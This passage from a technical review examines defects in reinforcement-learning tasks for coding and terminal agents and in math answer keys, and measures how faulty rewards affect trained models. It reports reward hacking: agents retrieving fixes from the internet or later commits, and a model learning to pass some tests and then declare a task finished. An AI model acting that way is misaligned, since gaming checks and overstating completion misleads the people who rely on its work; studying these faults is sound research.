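- SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name after each failed submission. This fault may lie in the software that served the tasks, since the feedback is not part of the original dataset.

Even after the team deleted the later history from OpenSWE, another public coding collection, the agent obtained the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, online material accounted for 11 of 19 full rewards. Looking only at the tests would not have revealed this, because the submitted patches could be entirely correct.

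Identical scores revealed a different problem in an environment where the task is to write a program that runs WebAssembly code. A program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

Zarov and colleagues report initial problems with nearly all the public environments they used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's developers similarly found public terminal tasks below their standard and trained instead on tasks from vendors and from their own generator.

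### Failed attempts at generated tasks

Low success rates can also lead an auditor to defects. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks for training agents. One of the organizations involved, the non-profit research group LAION, works with a collection of 5,000 generated Python tasks based on error reports. In May 2026, LAION examined 200 attempts at the 759 tasks that remained after a first filter and found that only 10 had succeeded.

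The containers had worked properly in all 200 attempts, so the infrastructure was not at fault. LAION sorted the 190 failures by hand and found that many of the tasks were impossible:

- In 30%, the tests asked for a fixture that was missing. A fixture is a piece of preparation code, such as one that creates a test database, and tests request it by name. The original project defined it in a shared file that the generator had not copied.
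- In 24%, the tests imported part of a software package that newer versions no longer contain.
- A smaller group had other faults of this kind, such as an outdated test command or a system program that the container lacked.

In each case, the tests stop with an error before they examine the model's work, so even a perfect solution earns nothing.

The first filter checked the task statements and compared the packages that the tests import with a list of available packages. It compared only top-level package names, so a test that imports `pandas.util.testing` passed because pandas was installed, even though current versions of pandas no longer include that module. The filter did not check for fixtures.

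A fail-to-pass check would have caught all these tasks, since no program can pass their tests. But that check needs a reference solution, and the task folders contain only a statement, tests, settings and a container recipe.

LAION wrote a second filter with seven rules, which kept 261 of the 759 tasks. On the 200 attempts, it would have removed 140 of the 190 failures and none of the 10 successes, raising the success rate from 5.0% to 16.7%. This test is biased in the filter's favor because LAION designed the rules from the same failures. Ten successes are also too few to show that the filter keeps sound tasks. A filter that discarded a quarter of all solvable tasks would still keep all ten about 6% of the time.

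The two filters together discarded 95% of the original collection, but that is not a defect rate in the usual sense, because many tasks failed only in the supplied container. Installing an older package or copying the shared file could make them solvable. The 50 failures that no rule explains may come from sound but hard tasks, or from tasks with underspecified statements or wrong expected values, which a filter that checks only the test code cannot detect.

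Selecting tasks that a strong model has solved removes those that are unsolvable at release, but the remaining tasks may not all be solvable for later users. Endless Terminals, a generated collection of command-line tasks, released 2,492 tasks after screening them with up to 16 attempts each by OpenAI's o3. The training log *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* records that 138 of them (5.5%) failed when a researcher tried to rebuild their containers. Some needed missing tools, and others could not download software through the researcher's network, so a different user might lose more or fewer tasks.

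## Training on audited and unaudited tasks

Audits count defects but do not measure how much those defects harm a model trained on the tasks. To measure the harm, researchers train copies of one model on task sets of different quality, then test the copies on problems outside those sets. The harm depends partly on how each kind of defect affects the training update.

### How a wrong reward changes the update

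In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, often eight or sixteen, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average. If the rewards in a group are r₁, …, r_G, attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the steps of an attempt with a positive score more likely and those of an attempt with a negative score less likely, in proportion to the size of the score.

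Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and four are correct. With sound tests, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct attempts score +1 and wrong ones −1. If the tests are too strict and accept only one of the correct attempts, the average falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The accepted attempt then scores (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and the other seven score about −0.38.

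| Attempts | Sound tests | Tests accept one correct attempt | Tests accept none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct attempt | +1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| Three other correct attempts | +1 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Four wrong attempts | −1 | −0.38 | 0 |

In the middle case, the update discourages three correct solutions as much as the four wrong ones. It also strongly reinforces whatever distinguishes the accepted attempt, such as the exact wording of an error message. Weak tests can do similar damage. If all eight attempts are wrong and the tests accept one, that attempt scores +2.65.

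A group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing but still uses computing time. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on R2E-Gym, 35.0% of the attempts in the first 127 updates were in groups where every attempt failed, and another 16.6% were in groups where every attempt passed.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues omitted this step, and the variant that Zhang and colleagues used for SWE-Gym usually omits it too. Without the division, the scores in the middle case are +0.875 and −0.125, with the same signs and seven-to-one ratio.

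### Over-strict tests that affect training

Zhang and colleagues traced how over-strict tests affected training on their sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks. Three training runs produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, and the model could learn only from the 2,365 groups with mixed rewards.

| Tasks in the sample | Number of tasks | Groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests, never solved before training | 57 (11.1%) | 21 (0.9%) |
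| Over-strict tests, sometimes solved before training | 85 (16.6%) | 461 (19.5%) |
| All other tasks | 370 (72.3%) | 1,883 (79.6%) |

Trainers often drop never-solved tasks. Doing so would remove 40% of the tasks with over-strict tests but only 4% of the mixed groups those tasks produce, so the tasks whose faulty rewards change the model would remain.

One of these tasks requires a warning when a user passes JSON text directly to a pandas function. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only this test. The training update therefore favored the developers' phrasing.

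Even a task that the model almost never solves can occasionally reinforce the wrong behavior. In the moto task about paginating a list of accounts, 30 of 40 attempts did what the issue asks and failed only the test of a second function, which the issue doesn't ask to change. The one rewarded attempt was also the only one that changed that function.

Zhang and colleagues could remove every suspect assertion from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and rerun the tests. Of 515 failed attempts at those tasks, 153 (30%) then passed. Of the 49 mixed groups, 26 contained at least one of these 153 attempts.

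### Training on the audited SWE-Gym tasks

The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. The original set is the sample described above. The audited set comes from SWE-Gym-Verified and has nearly the same mix of difficulty, including the same number of never-solved tasks. The third set replaces the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solves. The fourth is the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

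Each run had 80 updates, and each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The team trained three times on each set, with different random seeds. It then tested the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-Bench Pro V2, none from a repository in the training data.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
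| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored on average 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro V2 than models trained on the original tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, the three runs on audited tasks gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points over the starting model, and the three runs on original tasks gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. Every run on audited tasks beat every run on original tasks, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the two sets were equally good. The runs in each group used different seeds but the same tasks, so they don't show how much the gap would change with a different draw of 512 tasks.

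The gap between the two groups of models opened late in training. On 100 separate development tasks, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. Most of this decline doesn't appear in the benchmark scores because the team used the best checkpoint from each run, which for the original tasks came at update 20 or 30. The benchmark difference would probably be larger after a fixed 80 updates.

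Replacing the never-solved tasks brought an average gain of 0.9 points, well below the 3.9 for audited tasks. Without one run that did badly on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the gain would be 2.3 points. The set still contained 97 tasks with over-strict tests, and those that were sometimes solved supplied 19.9% of the mixed groups, about the same share as in the original set.

The audited set did better even though the set without never-solved tasks produced more mixed groups. Mixed groups made up 65.9% of all groups for the audited set, 70.8% for the set without never-solved tasks and 61.6% for the original. Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations for the audited set's result: it has fewer misleading rewards, and its hardest tasks are fair, so the model can eventually learn from them. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

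The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of repairing task statements, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired statements. The sets differ mainly because sound tasks replaced flawed ones. The benefit over SWE-Gym as released could be larger than 2.4 or 2.7 points, because the team had already screened the original sample. For example, never-solved tasks made up 15% of that sample, compared with 54% of the pool it came from.

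### Accepted and rejected tasks in Arctic-SWE

Liu and colleagues tested their audit by training Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 tasks their judge had accepted and, separately, on 7,500 comparison tasks from the same three collections. All the tasks had passed the fail-to-pass check. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where the team compared the two runs.

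About 91% of the comparison set consists of rejected tasks, whereas the judge did not accept 58% of the full pool, so the set does not represent ordinary unaudited data. The team added 657 accepted tasks because R2E-Gym had too few rejected ones. Training on the whole pool would probably do less harm than training on this set. The sets match in size and source but not in difficulty, and the rejected tasks have several kinds of fault, so the result cannot be attributed to over-strict or weak tests alone.

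In a separate experiment, the same team trained Qwen3.5-4B on all 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original statements and tests, although the judge had accepted only about half of those tasks without changes. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. A second run, on the 7,500 curated tasks from three collections, raised the score to 65.0%. Both trained models scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, and the R2E-Gym model was slightly ahead on the second version, at 60.5% against 59.7%. The two runs differed in the number of tasks and in some training settings, so they do not isolate the effect of curation, but they do show that a model can improve greatly when trained on a collection in which many tasks have known faults.

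### Why two experiments disagree about weak tests

Stricter tests made no detectable difference in the SWE-Gym experiment. Adding them to the audited set changed the score by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The three runs with stricter tests scored from 54.9% to 61.6% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

The model hardly adapted to the new tests during training. Its average reward was about 13 points lower on the tasks that received them, but the reward fell by about as much when the team applied the same tests to patches from models trained without them. In the two runs that the team could compare this way, training with the new tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

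Liu and colleagues trained one model on 4,889 tasks with the original weak tests and another on the same tasks with strengthened tests. The model trained with strengthened tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates.

| | SWE-Gym | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Tasks whose tests the team changed | 143 of 512 | all 4,889 |
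| What the new tests mostly check | existing behavior still works | the requested behavior is correct |
| Tasks that the model has mastered | stay in training | leave training |
| Length of the comparison | 80 updates | up to 350 updates |
| Runs per set | three | one |

The SWE-Gym result does not show that weak tests are harmless, because the new tests would have left most of the rewards for wrong patches in place. In a sample of patches that had passed during training, the new tests caught only 25% of the wrong ones. More than half of the wrong patches belonged to tasks without any new test.

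The two teams also targeted different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if the original code passed it, so their tests catch patches that break working code. Most of the tests that Liu and colleagues added fail on the original code (84% in SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, 51% in R2E-Gym). These tests can catch a patch that handles only the reported example, and catching such patches may teach a model more about fixing bugs.

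How training handles mastered tasks may also matter. Liu and colleagues permanently removed a task from training once all eight attempts in a group had passed. Weak tests can pass wrong patches, so a task may be removed before the model has learned to solve it. By update 250, the run with original tests had removed 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the run with strengthened tests, a difference of about 580 tasks. Some of that difference may reflect what the two models had learned by then, not only how the tests scored them. In the SWE-Gym experiment, no task could be removed early.

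Chance is another possible explanation, because Liu and colleagues trained only once on each set. The 3.6-point gap between 59.1% and 55.5% is smaller than the spread in the SWE-Gym experiment, where three runs on the same original tasks ranged from 58.1% to 62.3%, or 4.2 points. The strengthened run was ahead at every comparison, but checkpoints of one run are not independent. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, and with mastered tasks kept in training, would show how large the effect is and whether removing those tasks early causes it.

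Both teams measured success with benchmarks that can themselves accept wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

Answer leaks provide more direct evidence that models learn to exploit faulty rewards during training. In the run where the model learned to look up later commits in a project's history, attempts that did so earned about 0.30 more reward on average.

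### Filtered terminal tasks

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained one model on about 3,500 TMax tasks that GPT-5.4 had judged clean and then solved, and another on 3,500 tasks sampled at random from the full collection. Both runs started from a Qwen3-8B model already trained to imitate recorded terminal sessions.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Random tasks | Filtered tasks |
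|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 11.3 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 18.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

Training on the random tasks raised the average by 5.2 points, and training on the filtered ones raised it by 6.9. The random tasks therefore produced about three quarters of the gain that the filtered tasks did, even though GPT-5.4 had found a fault in nearly two thirds of the collection. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, the random tasks did slightly better than the filtered ones.

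Sounder rewards may not account for all of the remaining 1.7 points. Filtering also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, so fewer of the remaining tasks would have been too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. The filtered run also penalized the model for repeating nearly the same command with nearly the same result. This penalty improved scores in a separate experiment, and the paper does not say whether the random run used it. The published averages cover three seeds, but these are probably repeated evaluations rather than separate training runs, because the untrained Qwen3-8B also has a spread over three seeds.

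Yao and colleagues also trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered tasks and compared them with the published results of models trained on all of TMax. The models trained on the filtered tasks had gains from reinforcement learning that were on average 106% larger on OpenThoughts-TBLite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These percentages compare gains, not scores, so an improvement of two points instead of one counts as 100% larger. The two teams used somewhat different training systems.

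Whether faulty tasks help or harm can depend on the starting model. In an earlier experiment, the team trained on unfiltered TermiGen tasks, of which GPT-5.4 had judged only 10.1% clean, and gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. A model that had previously imitated a narrow set of terminal sessions earned more reward over time and did better on similar tasks, but its scores on other benchmarks fell. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a habit of passing some of the tests and then declaring the task finished. A model that had imitated a larger and more varied set of sessions improved on the other benchmarks with the same tasks and rewards.

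### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

Researchers can set the defect rate of a mathematics dataset by replacing correct answer keys with wrong ones. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using sixteen attempts per problem and four kinds of reward.

| What earns the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | the standard for comparison |
| A wrong answer that the same model had given earlier | 9.0 points below the standard on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC |
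| Any answer in the required format | similar to training on the model's wrong answers, or up to 5.6 points better |
| A random answer, such as a number from 1 to 1,000 | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the model before training |

MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of competition problems. The wrong answers come from a set that Zhu and Kang had rechecked to remove correct answers mislabeled as wrong. Shao and colleagues trained on the set before this correction and found a loss of less than 5 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang argue that the correct answers left in that set made the damage look smaller than it was.

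A model can easily repeat its own mistakes, so it earned 149% more reward on average during training when its wrong answers were used as keys than when the keys were correct. With the wrong keys, its outputs also became less varied, and its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training. Keys chosen by majority vote can contain this kind of error.

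An attempt that matches a random answer key is almost certainly wrong, yet it scores about +3.9 if it is the only success among sixteen attempts. Few attempts would match a random key, so most groups would provide no training signal, but the high scores for the rare matches could help explain why random keys did the most damage. Zhu and Kang do not test this explanation.

Their results at lower rates matter more for audits, since no real collection is likely to have only wrong keys. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. They found a measurable loss at 20% to 30% and no safe rate. Chance may have affected the result at 10%, since 1.5 points on MATH-500 is only seven or eight problems. The steady decline across all the rates is better evidence than the result at any one rate.

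### Why other experiments found more tolerance

Other researchers have reported that models tolerate much higher error rates. According to Zhu and Kang, Lv and colleagues found large gains on MATH-500 even when they flipped up to 40% of rewards at random.

If the program flips each reward at random with probability e, a correct attempt earns 1 − e on average and a wrong attempt earns e. The difference, 1 − 2e, is positive as long as e is below 50%. At 40%, correct attempts average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so the updates point in the right direction over many attempts. A wrong answer key, however, gives a correct attempt nothing every time, so the error doesn't average out. Over-strict tests and wrong answer keys in released collections cause this repeatable kind of error.

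*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models while varying the share of problems with wrong labels from 0 to 90%. Qwen models, which had already trained on a lot of math, continued to improve on math and science problems despite the errors. Llama models did worse on math problems once at least half of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems, which were less familiar to them.

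During training, the Llama models earned nearly the same reward at every error rate, which suggests that they memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on additional mathematical text and worked reasoning, and it then learned to solve new problems even with noisy rewards. As with the TermiGen tasks, the harm depended on what the model had learned beforehand.

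The studies also define success differently. A model can improve on its starting point and still perform well below the level it would have reached with correct answer keys. Zhang and colleagues note that even random rewards improve some models at mathematics, so improvement alone does not show that the rewards are sound. Zhu and Kang's comparison with correct keys is more useful to a builder deciding whether to pay for an audit, but it uses only one math model, and the harm from incorrect keys could be larger or smaller for others.

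Changing the training method did not make up for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, including one that corrects for a known error rate, on data with half the keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained with correct keys.

Their last experiment used real human mistakes. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 database questions from BIRD, once with the original answers and once with the corrected ones. On a separate corrected test set, the models trained on corrected answers scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. The original set's 62% error rate is far above the rates that most audits of answer keys have found, so errors in a typical math collection would probably lower scores less.
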